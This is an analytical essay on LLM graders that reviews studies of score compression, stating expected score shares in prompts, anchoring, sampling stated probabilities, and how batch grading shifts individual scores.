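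The new share may also be unknown, and Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled items. Their method corrects every item's probabilities using an initial guess at the shares, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. In the test with a true share of 10%, the estimate averaged 14.7%, which was close enough to raise accuracy to 93.6%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still counts this among the state-of-the-art methods, but notes that it depends on a reasonably accurate classifier whose probabilities match real frequencies. The method also starts from the old shares, so it doesn't help an operator who doesn't know the shares reflected in the model's probabilities.

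### Why the best predictions are compressed

On a scale with many points, the pull toward common bands becomes a pull toward the average. Let T be an item's true score and Z the grader's score. Standardise both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let r be the correlation between them. Now multiply the grader's scores by some number a, which sets their spread. The average squared error is

E[(T − aZ)²] = 1 − 2ar + a²

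The error is smallest when a equals r. The best predictions therefore have a spread of r, narrower than the true scores, and an error of 1 − r². Stretching them to the full spread (a = 1) gives an error of 2 − 2r, and giving every item the average score (a = 0) gives an error of 1. When r is 0.5, the best predictions have an error of 0.75 and the stretched ones have an error of 1, no better than giving every item the average score.

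Designers of educational tests often convert scores from one test's scale to another's. They can either predict each score as accurately as possible or preserve the second test's mean and spread. In *Quantifying Error and Uncertainty Reductions in Scaling Functions*, Moses (2014) measures how much each method reduces the typical error compared with giving everyone the mean.

| Correlation with the truth | Squared error, best predictions | Squared error, full spread | Typical error removed, best predictions | Typical error removed, full spread |
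|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 56% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 40% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 13% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.40 | 5% | −18% |

Restoring the full spread adds little error at correlations of 0.8 and above, but below 0.5 it produces more error than ignoring the grader's scores, at least by this measure.

The derivation explains why the corrected scores in Lyu and Thompson's audit clustered around the mean. At best, those scores explained 8.5% of the variation in the workers' ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.29. The best predictions at that correlation have less than a third of the spread of the workers' ratings. Stretching them to match that spread would raise the squared error to about 1.42, well above the 1.0 from giving every response the average rating. Noise in the workers' ratings makes the graders look worse than they are, but the ratings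 would have to be about two-thirds noise for the graders' correlation with underlying quality to reach 0.5.

Compression alone therefore doesn't prove that a grader is faulty. An ideal grader's scores rise by only r² points for each extra point in the true scores. The essay graders whose scores rose by 0.29 to 0.44 points match ideal graders with correlations of 0.54 to 0.66. Whether they were ideal depends on their actual correlations.

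An operator with an anchor set can check this by fitting a line that predicts the human scores from the grader's. A slope of 1 means the grader's spread suits its accuracy. A slope above 1 means the scores are too compressed, and a slope below 1 means they are too spread out. The slope does not measure inflation.

### When spread is worth its price

Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple-goal estimates in two-stage hierarchical models*, point out that the estimates with the lowest squared error can do badly at ranking items and at showing how the true values are distributed. They proposed estimates that perform well on all three goals, though no single set can be the best at each. According to *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models*, a wrong assumed distribution harms such estimates more than ordinary ones, which matters for target distributions.

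Selection is the easiest case. If an operator can publish only 20 of 200 answers, someone has to choose 20, however weak the evidence is. Taking the 20 highest-scoring answers is the best available choice, and its errors come from the limited places and the grader's weak ability to tell good answers from bad. Stretching the scores won't change which answers are chosen.

Rare cases call for a different cut-off because the two kinds of error seldom cost the same. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screening, where a false alarm means a second look at a suitcase and a miss can mean a bomb on a plane. Costs add a second term to the cut-off:

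c = d′/2 + [ln(share of ordinary items / share of top items) + ln(cost of a false award / cost of a miss)] / d′

Suppose the top band is for answers that need urgent human review. In the 10% example, if missing an urgent answer is nine times as bad as a needless review, the two logarithms cancel and the cut-off falls to 0.5. The grader then flags 35% of answers and catches 69% of the urgent ones. Flagging 10% is the best policy only if a miss is about 3.5 times as bad as a needless review. Operators who set a quota without weighing the two errors are implicitly choosing such a ratio, and the ratio a quota implies changes with how well the grader separates urgent answers from the rest.

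The last case is reporting what share of items is excellent. In the 10% example, labels that minimise errors are useless for this because they put the share at 0.8%. A quota of 10% gives the right share only because the operator supplied it. A better method is to leave the labels unchanged and average the grader's probabilities that each item is in the top band. If those probabilities are accurate, they average 10%.

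The average will still be wrong if the base rate is wrong. If the operator told the ideal grader that 10% of items were top items when the true share was 30%, the grader's probabilities would average about 12% with d′ at 1.

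## Experiments that put the expected shares in the prompt

Few researchers have tested what an LLM grader does when its prompt states the expected shares. In the most detailed test, published in a student research journal, Sanghi described the shares in words and had DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B label 5,099 segments from 500 American school essays. A segment is one part of an argument, such as a claim or a rebuttal. Human raters had labelled about 4% of the segments Ineffective, 79% Adequate and 17% Effective.

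### Telling the grader that most work is adequate

Sanghi began with two prompts, one that left the labels undefined and one that included the full rubric. The rubric lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 37.6% to 29.8%, so Sanghi wrote a third prompt that kept the rubric, stated that most segments are Adequate, and told the models to prefer that label unless a segment was clearly strong or weak. It also gave advice on three kinds of segment that both models often got wrong. Sanghi treats the results as exploratory because the third prompt was written in response to errors on the same essays used to test it.

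| Measure | DeepSeek-R1, rubric | DeepSeek-R1, third prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, rubric | Qwen2.5-7B, third prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.298 | 0.576 | 0.522 | 0.682 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.036 | 0.060 | 0.091 | 0.101 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.450 | 0.409 |
| QWK | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.178 | 0.170 |

Accuracy rose by 28 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Chance agreement rose by 28 and 17 points, calculated from the published accuracy and kappa using kappa = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). So nearly all of the gain is what a grader would get by using the most common label more often, regardless of which segments it gave that label to. Both models still scored below the 79% accuracy that a grader would get by always answering "Adequate".

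To find out which addition mattered, Sanghi tested four versions of the prompt with Qwen2.5-7B on 40% of the essays. Accuracy was 0.499 with the rubric alone, 0.580 with the advice on particular segments, 0.689 with the statement about shares, and 0.693 with both. At least for this model, adding the statement about shares alone produced almost all of the improvement.

Even this test can't separate the effect of stating that most segments are Adequate from the effect of telling the model to prefer that label. It also reports accuracy but not balanced accuracy.

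### Signs of a moved cut-off

In theory, knowing the true shares should raise a grader's cut-offs for rare bands without making it better at telling the bands apart, and Sanghi's results look much like that. A grader that needs stronger evidence for both outer labels will get more Adequate segments right and fewer of the others. If it gets ten percentage points more of the Adequate segments right and ten points fewer in each of the other bands, accuracy gains 7.9 points and loses 2.1, while balanced accuracy gains 3.3 and loses 6.7.

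Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 16 points, but its balanced accuracy fell by four. DeepSeek-R1's balanced accuracy hardly changed, and QWK changed little for either model.

Some other measures did improve. Errors of two bands, such as calling an Ineffective segment Effective, fell from 5.2% to 1.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 1.0% to 0.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, though a grader that always answers "Adequate" never makes such an error. Sanghi's main measure, macro-F1, rose from 0.270 to 0.367 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.379 to 0.413 for Qwen2.5-7B. Macro-F1 scores each band by combining the share of its segments that the grader finds with the share of the grader's labels for that band that are right, then averages the scores. Part of the increase can also come from the wider use of Adequate, since finding more Adequate segments raises that band's score.

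Qwen2.5-7B's labels came close to the human distribution. Its published error rates imply that it labelled about 2% of segments Ineffective, 77% Adequate and 20% Effective. But it agreed with humans on only 12% of the segments they labelled Ineffective and 31% of those they labelled Effective.

With the same prompt, DeepSeek-R1 remained far from the target. It still labelled about a quarter of the segments "Ineffective", and 89% of those labels were wrong. Its "Adequate" labels were right 79% of the time, no more often than if it had chosen those segments at random.

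The larger Qwen2.5-72B rarely used the top label. It labelled only 88 segments Effective, compared with about 1,000 for the 7B model, and identified 3% of the truly Effective ones. Its accuracy was higher than the 7B model's (75.5%), but its balanced accuracy was slightly lower (0.394). If we treat "Effective or not" as a two-band problem, these figures put the cut-off at about 2.2 for the 72B model and 0.9 for the 7B model. The d′ values are about 0.3 for the 72B model and 0.4 for the 7B model, too close to tell apart with such rounded data. But Sanghi tested the 72B model only with the third prompt, so it may have avoided the top label with the other prompts too.

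These results don't show a large improvement in discrimination, but they don't rule out a small change. Balanced accuracy and QWK can both change when a cut-off moves, and a three-label scale doesn't capture any ordering within a band. The human labels are also noisy, since two trained raters gave the same label only 71.8% of the time.

The third prompt may have made the comments to students worse. Sanghi asked GPT-4o-mini to compare the comments that DeepSeek-R1 wrote under the first and third prompts. Where both prompts had produced the correct label, GPT-4o-mini rated the first prompt's comments better in 23.2% of cases and the third's better in 13.7%, with the rest tied. Sanghi suggests that steering a model toward Adequate may make its comments less rich, but no human rater checked this.

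### Prompts with exact percentages

Chopra and colleagues tested numerical shares when they evaluated Attune, the tool that fits scores to a target distribution and to comparisons between pairs of items. They used three tasks:

- 86 simulated patients from a mass casualty exercise, scored from 1 to 4 for the severity of their injuries
- 500 student essays about the effects of computers, scored from 1 to 6 for persuasiveness
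- 500 products, scored from 0 to 2 for relevance to the search "upholstered bed"

The researchers compared Attune with an ordinary scoring prompt improved by GEPA, a program in which a language model studies a prompt's failures and proposes rewrites. In one condition, GEPA searched for a prompt whose scores came as close as possible to the true distribution, and Attune was given the same distribution as a target. The researchers computed that distribution from the human scores, so this was a best case that an operator with unscored work could not count on.

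GEPA wrote the expected shares into the prompts. The shares for essays were about 2% at a score of 1, 2% at 2, 10% at 3, 52% at 4, 28% at 5 and 6% at 6. The shares were 28%, 24%, 38% and 10% for patients, and 46%, 30% and 24% for products.

Other conditions gave the grader one scored example per band or the dataset's written rubric. The table compares all of these with a grader that always picks the most common score.

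| Task and method | No feedback | Scored examples | True shares | Rubric | Always the commonest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, prompt | 12% | 31% | 46% | 41% | 52% |
| Essays, Attune | 18% | 43% | 61% | 58% | 52% |
| Patients, prompt | 36% | 46% | 44% | 78% | 38% |
| Patients, Attune | 60% | 63% | 58% | 86% | 38% |
| Products, prompt | 54% | 54% | 52% | 56% | 46% |
| Products, Attune | 56% | 57% | 64% | 62% | 46% |

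The true shares helped most with the essays. Without feedback, accuracy was 12%, below the 17% expected from choosing among the six scores at random, so the scores must often have been in the wrong part of the scale. Adding the shares raised accuracy to 46%, but giving every essay a 4 would still have been more accurate.

A grader that assigned essay scores at random in the true proportions would be right 36% of the time. So about 24 of the 34 points gained could have come from matching the shares, without any skill at telling essays apart. Attune reached 61%, above both benchmarks. It had the same shares, but it also used comparisons between essays to decide which should score higher.

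The results for the other tasks were weaker. On the patients, the prompt gained eight points (about seven people) and Attune lost two (about two people). On the products, the prompt lost two points. Chopra and colleagues give no margins of error, and changes this small could be chance. Attune's gain of eight points on the products, about 40 items, is less likely to be chance.

In the patient dataset, the shares didn't convey what each score meant. The rubric reserves a 4 for people who are unlikely to survive and gives a 3 to those who can be saved by care within an hour. The prompt that GEPA wrote from the shares gave the right percentage for a 4, but defined it as a threat to life or limb, or a need for immediate intervention. The prompt with the rubric reached 78% accuracy, compared with 44% for the prompt with the shares.

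The essay prompt described scores of 5 and 6 as suitable for only "a small minority", although its own percentages put 34% of essays there. Both prompts also contained new guidance on quality or severity, so the percentages may not account for all of the gains or losses.

The evaluation also omits the score distributions that the prompts produced, so it doesn't show how closely the grader followed the percentages in the prompt. It reports accuracy but no rank correlation, which would show whether the ordering improved. The choice of model may also matter. When Chopra and colleagues ran Attune with four different models on 100 essays, without feedback, the average QWK between the models' final scores was only 0.42.

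### When experts find a target objectionable

Chopra and colleagues also watched eight professionals use Attune, and four of them tried its distribution control. Two teaching assistants thought a fixed distribution was often desirable for grading on a curve or screening résumés for limited places, where the decision itself limits how many people can get each result.

An emergency surgeon, a property lawyer and a specialist in healthcare compliance were more wary. They said a target could be "objectionable" in sensitive fields such as clinical triage, where the distribution has to come from the cases. If 30% of today's patients are critical, a target of 10% would cause some of them to be rated less than critical. They still thought targets could be useful for exploring the data, for example to see which patients would be ranked most urgent if only a few could be.

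### How much weight a model gives the number

Laubrock's study of AI-text detection shows whether the grader responded to the size of the stated share, which neither of the previous experiments does. Its prompts differed only in whether they said that 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written, and Laubrock measured how far this moved the log-odds that the model gave to "AI". Going from 20% to 80% changes the prior odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal judge's log-odds should rise by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text.

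These are the results for four models without assistant training, averaged over three collections of texts and both orders of the two answers:

| Model | Rise in log-odds | Share of the ideal rise | Odds multiplied by | Variation between texts (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.40 | 51% | 4.1 | 0.27 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 36% | 2.7 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 | 18% | 1.6 | 0.11 |
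| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 | 6% | 1.2 | 0.08 |

All four moved in the right direction but not far enough. For Qwen3 8B, the log-odds rose by a fairly uniform amount, averaging 1.40 with a standard deviation of 0.27 between texts. Adding the same amount to every text's log-odds leaves the texts in the same order, so this is more direct evidence of a moved cut-off than the essay studies provide.

This finding may not carry over to grading. Detecting AI text involves only two possible answers. LLM graders also mostly run on models with assistant training, which tended to overreact to the stated share in Laubrock's study. An operator who writes "10%" in the prompt therefore can't assume that the grader will give that figure the right weight.

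### Other cues about the scale

Operators can also influence how a grader uses its scale through cues that don't mention shares. Researchers have tested some of these cues more carefully than stated shares, and the results show that a number in a prompt can have unpredictable effects.

One such cue is an earlier score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt presented the text as a revision and showed a previous score. The researchers drew that score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it contained no information about the text. Over about 185,000 valid responses, seven of the eight models gave lower scores than they did when the prompt didn't mention a revision or a previous score.

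The drop varied widely across models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.3-70B's fell by only 0.03. The share of responses at or above the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

Sometimes it made little difference how low the earlier score was. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 had a 93% chance of printing a 5 when the prompt included no earlier score. With an earlier score in the prompt, it almost always printed a 4, whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on a summarisation text, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score.

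A grader might become stricter whenever a prompt mentions a distribution, whatever the percentages are, and a test with only one set of percentages can't rule that out. The anchoring experiment has a similar weakness because the prompts with an earlier score also included an attempt number. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that they would need a matching prompt with an irrelevant number to isolate the score's effect.

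Warning the model to ignore the earlier score didn't reliably help. On the summarisation text, GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt and by 0.46 with the warning. Asking it to reason through each criterion increased the drop to 0.63 points. The warning helped in a separate test on marketing messages, where GPT-4.1 chose one of three compliance labels. Showing it a wrong label cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, but with the warning, accuracy fell only to 74.4%.

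A scored reference example is a less direct cue than stating the expected shares. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, asked GPT-5.4 to score four answers to each of 1,753 questions from 1 to 10. A question counted as correct only if the best answer got the highest score outright. With one call per answer, accuracy was 71.7%. Adding an example with its score raised this to between 72.4% and 73.8%, and a poor example helped slightly more than a good one. The margins of error were about two points, so the gains are uncertain.

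The benefit of including an example disappeared when Lail and Markham averaged eight calls per answer. Accuracy was 81.5% without an example and between 81.0% and 81.7% with one. They argue that the example mostly reduces noise, which averaging does better. An example from an unrelated category worked about as well as one from the same category, which supports their argument.

Adding one sentence on what to look for in each category, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, raised accuracy from 81.5% to 83.6% even after averaging. Unlike a reference score or a target share, that sentence gives the grader a better basis for comparing answers.

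The experiment provides little evidence about inflation, because it only checked which of four answers ranked first. The reference scores also came from GPT-5.4, so if that model scores everything two points too high, its example will too. To bring a grader closer to a human scale, an operator would need examples scored by humans, and even those failed for one of the graders in Lyu and Thompson's audit.

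A prompt can also describe what earns the maximum. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5-mini often did not give the top score on an unusual scale. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave a 7.0, equivalent to 80 out of 100, in 58.5% of cases. On a 0–5 scale, it gave full marks in 78.9% of cases.

Kim and colleagues then told the model to give the stated maximum to any fully correct or excellent response. They counted how often its converted score differed by more than 10 points from its score on the 0–5 scale. The results below are for the scale from 6.2 to 7.2.

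| Benchmark | Range only | List of allowed scores | Description of what earns the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| Coding problems (LiveCodeBench) | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

The description helped most on questions with clearly right or wrong answers. "Fully correct" is easy to apply to a mathematics problem, but deciding whether an open-ended answer is "excellent" takes the same judgement the scale was meant to record.

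Kim and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's scores with its own scores on another scale, so the fall in disagreement shows that the scores became more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. The description could even make things worse for an operator with too many 9s and 10s, because on these unusual scales it brought the scores closer to a 0–5 pattern in which most answers already got full marks. A demanding description of a 10 might work better for that operator than a general one, but Kim and colleagues did not test that.

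### Tests that are still missing

No published study appears to have given an LLM grader the same work several times while changing only the percentages expected in each score band, using both true and false figures. Such a study would show whether the grader follows the percentages or just becomes more cautious. It could also present the shares as background information in one version of the prompt and as an instruction in another, since Sanghi's prompt did both at once. It would need to measure how the grader ranks the work as well as the final distribution of scores.

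Attune ran on GPT-4.1, and Sanghi's graders are of a similar age or older, so neither experiment shows how the strongest models of late 2026 respond to stated shares.

Peer review would be a natural place for such a test, because conferences publish their acceptance rates and LLM reviewers are often too generous. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), 479 of 500 rejected papers got ratings high enough for acceptance. The researchers tried prompts with and without reference papers, and one that told the model to be a tough evaluator, and found that changing the prompt could shift the distribution of ratings drastically. But an instruction to be tough doesn't tell the model what share of papers to accept. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) used a real acceptance rate, 31.7%, but only to set a threshold after the models had rated the papers.

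*PaperScorer* (2026) trained a model to predict acceptance and gave Claude Code a separate probability for each of the 500 conference papers it was reviewing. Claude's accuracy rose from 63.0% to 70.6%, but 70% of the papers were rejects, so rejecting every paper would have been almost as accurate. Most of the gain came from the 13.6% of papers that Claude switched from accept to reject, and 77.9% of those switches were right. Because each probability was evidence about a particular paper, the result doesn't show what effect the overall acceptance rate would have had by itself.

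The effect of a false share on grading is also unknown. Laubrock's models moved toward whichever share the prompt stated, 20% or 80%, though at least one of those was false for the same texts. Wrong definitions can have a similar effect. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had models label toxic messages using definitions borrowed from other datasets. This changed the labels without lowering the models' stated confidence. If false shares work the same way, an operator could not rely on the grader's confidence to reveal the mistake.

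## Grading one item at a time and grading in batches

An operator who adds "about 10% should score 9 or 10" to a prompt usually sends that prompt with one answer at a time. The grader has no access to the other scores during each call, so it cannot meet the quota, no matter how capable it is.

A grader that scores every answer separately cannot guarantee that exactly 20 of any 200 answers land in the top band. Suppose one could, and a new answer replaced one of the 20. The other 199 scores wouldn't change, so the new answer would have to get a top score to keep the total at 20. If it instead replaced one of the other 180, it would have to get a lower score. But its score can't depend on which answer it replaced, so no such grader exists. Random scoring doesn't help, because the number of top scores would then vary from one run to the next.

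At best, the grader can give the top score to 10% of answers on average over some population. If the chatbot improves, more answers pass the cut-off and the share rises. Even if nothing changes, about one in twenty random sets of 200 answers will have fewer than 12 top scores or more than 28.

The instruction can still change individual scores. If it makes the model grade more strictly, answers just above the old cut-off lose their top score, while excellent and poor answers keep their scores. Repeated calls on the same answer would still mostly return the same score. If the instruction has no effect, every answer keeps its score, so the shares don't change.

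The model could also treat the 10% as a probability and give top scores at random. In the crudest version, every answer has a 10% chance of a top score, so only about a tenth of the best answers get one, and two identical answers land in different bands 18% of the time. The better lottery described earlier uses each answer's own chance of being a top answer. Even then, if that chance is 22%, two calls would give the same answer different results 34% of the time.

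### Can a model follow a stated probability?

Randomising would also require the model to produce outcomes at a stated rate, which language models do badly. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, told open-weight models what percentage of the time a coin lands on heads, then measured the probability the models gave to "heads". Models without assistant training mostly gave heads 60–80%, whatever the stated percentage. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated percentage was close to 0% or 100%. In the one model family tested for size, larger models did no better than small ones.

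Laubrock's models without assistant training did respond to a stated share, though too weakly. They judged texts instead of predicting coin flips, and most were newer than the models in the coin test, so the coin result may not apply to every use of a percentage.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls it chose A every time. When they swapped the percentages, its answer switched to B, so the model was using the percentages only to pick the likelier option. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

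Raising the temperature would not fix this. On some targets, the model gave its first choice such a high probability that Jang and colleagues estimate a 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17, but the maximum is 2.

They also found that instruction tuning made sampling worse. In one model family, the share of answers that would have to change to match the target rose from 24% in the base model to 44% after the last stage of training. This seems to conflict with the coin study, where instruction-tuned models did better. One possible explanation is that instruction tuning makes a model more responsive to the stated number but also more certain of a single answer. That would help near 0% and 100%, where giving the same answer every time nearly matches the target, but hurt in between.

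Newer models have the same problem. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions with 1,000 separate calls each. Ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution. On a target of 70% ones and 30% zeros, seven models missed by about 30 percentage points, the error a model would make by answering 1 every time. When the models produced all 1,000 draws in a single response, none missed this target by more than 16 points.

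Models also miss a stated share when meeting it is only part of a larger task, as it would be in grading. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write medical multiple-choice questions, one per call, and to spread the correct answers evenly over positions A to D. GPT-4o put 46.8% of the correct answers at B and 5.5% at D.

A model can randomise much better if it has a source of randomness. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, put a random number in the prompt, and all but the smallest Qwen3 models could use it to choose evenly among ten options. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, had models write a random string and calculate their choice from it. With this method, DeepSeek-R1 came about as close to a 30/70 target split as a conventional random-number generator did.

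Training also helps models match a stated distribution. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained a small model that had given heads a 67.8% chance when the prompt specified 0.5%. After training, it gave heads a 4.1% chance. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) also trains models to do this.

None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026. Better sampling would be of little use to a grader anyway, because an operator who wanted random scores could generate them with a line of code. The habit of always picking the likelier option is more relevant to grading. A grader that treated "10% score 9 or 10" the same way would put far fewer than 10% of items in the top band, like the error-minimising grader described earlier.

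### What the rest of the batch does to a score

When all the answers are in one prompt, the model can at least count the scores in each band, and the operator can check them against the quota. But grading answers together also changes their scores, even without a quota.

In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured this with five open-weight models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. The models rated social-media comments for harm, graded short science answers against a reference answer, and predicted the star ratings of reviews. Each task had 2,000 items. The models graded every item alone, then three more times in random batches of 25. The researchers set one cutoff on each scale, such as "correct" or four stars and above, and counted how often an item's grade crossed it.

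| Task | Decisions changed by a new random batch | Decisions changed by a trivial change to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments | 13.0–16.2% | 4.4–6.5% |
| Short science answers | 10.7–21.7% | 4.2–8.4% |
| Star ratings | 2.9–3.9% | 1.3–2.2% |

The ranges cover the five models. The last column gives the largest effect from any one of three changes, which were renaming the items' labels, rewording the instruction and running the same prompts one at a time. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6–15% of their decisions on the first two tasks.

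In one case, Qwen3-4B marked a student's answer correct when it graded the answer alone. It marked the same answer partially correct in two random batches and correct in a third, with a stated probability of at least 85% each time.

These changes would hardly have shown up in an ordinary accuracy check. Xie and Alanwar used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the grader gives a random item that humans put above the line a higher score than a random item they put below it, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the harm and science tasks, grading in batches changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010.

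The two results are compatible because a grader can make the same number of mistakes on different items. If two sets of decisions each disagree with the human labels on 30% of items, they can disagree with each other on anything from 0% to 60%.

A small effect on scores can also change many decisions. Suppose an item's underlying score has a normal distribution, the line is at the median, and D is the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from the batch and not from the item. Then

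share of decisions that change = arccos(1 − D) / π

The share of decisions that change is 4.5% when D is 1% and 14.4% when D is 10%. Xie and Alanwar estimated D at 6–24% on the harm and science tasks.

Batching can also change the share of items in each band. Gemma-4 put 49% of the comments above the harm threshold when it graded them one at a time, but only 31% when it graded them in batches. An operator who had adjusted a prompt to produce the right shares with single-item grading would have to adjust it again after switching to batches.

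### Neighbours, order and earlier scores

Xie and Alanwar then changed the order of the other items, an item's own position, and the choice of neighbours in different combinations. On the harm and science tasks, the order of the other items accounted for 42–69% of the variation between batches, and the item's own position for 9–32%. The choice of neighbours accounted for 15% on average, not counting its combined effect with position.

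Grading the same batch in several orders and taking a majority vote averages out the effects of order and position. It can't remove the effect of the other items in the batch, because they are the same in every order. Majority votes over nine orders required nine times as many grading runs and still left 52–60% of the grade changes between batches. The researchers estimate from a statistical model that 4.5–8.9% of all items would still change grade between batches, however many orders were used.

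Regrading items in new random batches doesn't recover the scores they get alone. On the harm and science tasks, a single batch disagreed with the single-item decision on 10.9–19.8% of items, and a majority vote over 15 random batches still disagreed on 8.4–17.8%. Batching therefore shifts some decisions consistently, as well as adding noise. Where the majority vote and the single-item decision differed, the majority vote matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task.

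When a model grades a batch of 25 items, its score for one item can be influenced by the texts of the other 24 and by the scores it has already written. To separate these effects, Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it scored a chosen item and edited what came before. On the harm and science tasks, replacing only the earlier scores with scores from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, while replacing only the texts changed 9–26%.

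Replacing both the earlier texts and their scores changed 9–22% of decisions, less than the effects of replacing each alone added together. Some of the changes from replacing only one probably came from scores that no longer matched the texts. The earlier scores themselves also matter, because lowering them all by one level, where possible, changed 8–54% of decisions.

Changing the batch has less effect on easy tasks because fewer items are close to the line. The models were very good at star ratings, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.72–0.83 on the other two tasks. A new batch still changed the rating for 16–21% of reviews, but mostly by one star on the same side of the line, such as from five to four. Those changes also matter to an operator who cares about every band, not just one line.

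Document ranking has a similar problem. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) compared five trained models that scored 20 passages per prompt and ranked them almost equally well. They reordered the passages and checked which ones passed a fixed score threshold each time. The overlap between the sets that passed averaged only 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the model, where 1 means identical sets. None of the prompt changes they tested clearly made these sets more stable, but training a model to give each passage the same score in different orders helped.

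Operators mostly use batches to save money, but they can often save nearly as much without them. Some providers charge a tenth of the normal price or less for text that is the same in every call, if that text comes first and is long enough. With 1,000 tokens of instructions and 200 per answer, grading in batches of 25 costs as much as 240 full-price input tokens per answer. Grading each answer separately costs as much as 1,200 without the discount and 300 with it.

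### What a quota would add

*Judged in Company* set no quotas, so all of these changes were side effects, but a quota would make some of them intentional. Suppose only two answers in a batch of 20 can score 9 or 10. If an excellent answer replaces a weak one, the answer that was second best may drop to third and lose its top score, even though it hasn't changed and the grader may judge it to be just as good as before. Reordering the batch can't fix this, because the excellent answer is still in it.

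The side effects would also remain, and they matter more for a narrow band. If the line is at the top 10% instead of the median, and a tenth of the variation comes from the batch, the same statistical model implies that about 6% of all items change sides. That is less than at the median, but about three in ten of the items with a top score in one batch would miss it in another. This estimate is rough because D can vary across the scale. A quota fixes the number of top scores in each batch, but it doesn't make the grader's choice of answers more stable.

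The earlier scores might also matter more, because a model that writes its scores one after another has to use them to keep count. If it has given out both top scores by the time it reaches the fifteenth answer, it must give that answer a lower score or break the quota. A model that reasons before answering could avoid this by ranking the whole batch first. The models in *Judged in Company* wrote their scores directly, so the study doesn't show how much that would help.

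Even then, the operator should check the count. Gu and colleagues found that models often produced the wrong number of values when asked for 1,024 at once, and that the values sometimes repeated in a cycle of ten. Counting top scores in a batch of 20 is much easier, but the count can be correct even if the wrong answers received those scores.

### Keeping a running tally

An operator who wants to grade one answer per call could have a program count the scores and add a running tally to each prompt, such as "so far, 12 of 80 answers have scored 9 or 10; the target is 10%". This gives each call information about earlier scores that it would otherwise lack, but it also makes each score depend on the answers graded before it.

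Suppose a grader reads ten answers one at a time, three of them are excellent, and it must give exactly one 9, the top score. If the excellent answers come first, the first might get the 9 and the other two miss out. If the grader waits for something better, it might reach the last answer with the 9 still unused and give it to mediocre work. Mathematicians call this the secretary problem. If candidates arrive in random order and can only be compared with earlier ones, the optimal strategy picks the best of a large group only about 37% of the time. A grader with a good rubric can do better because it has some idea of what excellent work looks like, but it still has to score each answer before reading the rest.

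Nobody appears to have tested a tally like this on an LLM grader, but related experiments suggest what might happen. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for random digits one at a time and showed it all its earlier digits. The overall shares came reasonably close to even, but the model tended to avoid digits it had recently used. A grader with the same tendency would be less likely to give a 9 right after another 9, regardless of the answer's quality. Showing the model only its last digit gave strongly biased results.

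A list of earlier scores could also have the opposite effect. In the coin study, example flips in the prompt influenced the models' predictions more than the stated percentage did, moving them toward the pattern in the examples. If a grader has already given 70 answers an 8, a list of those scores might encourage another 8 instead of correcting the imbalance. A tally that gives only the count and the target might avoid this, but that is also untested.

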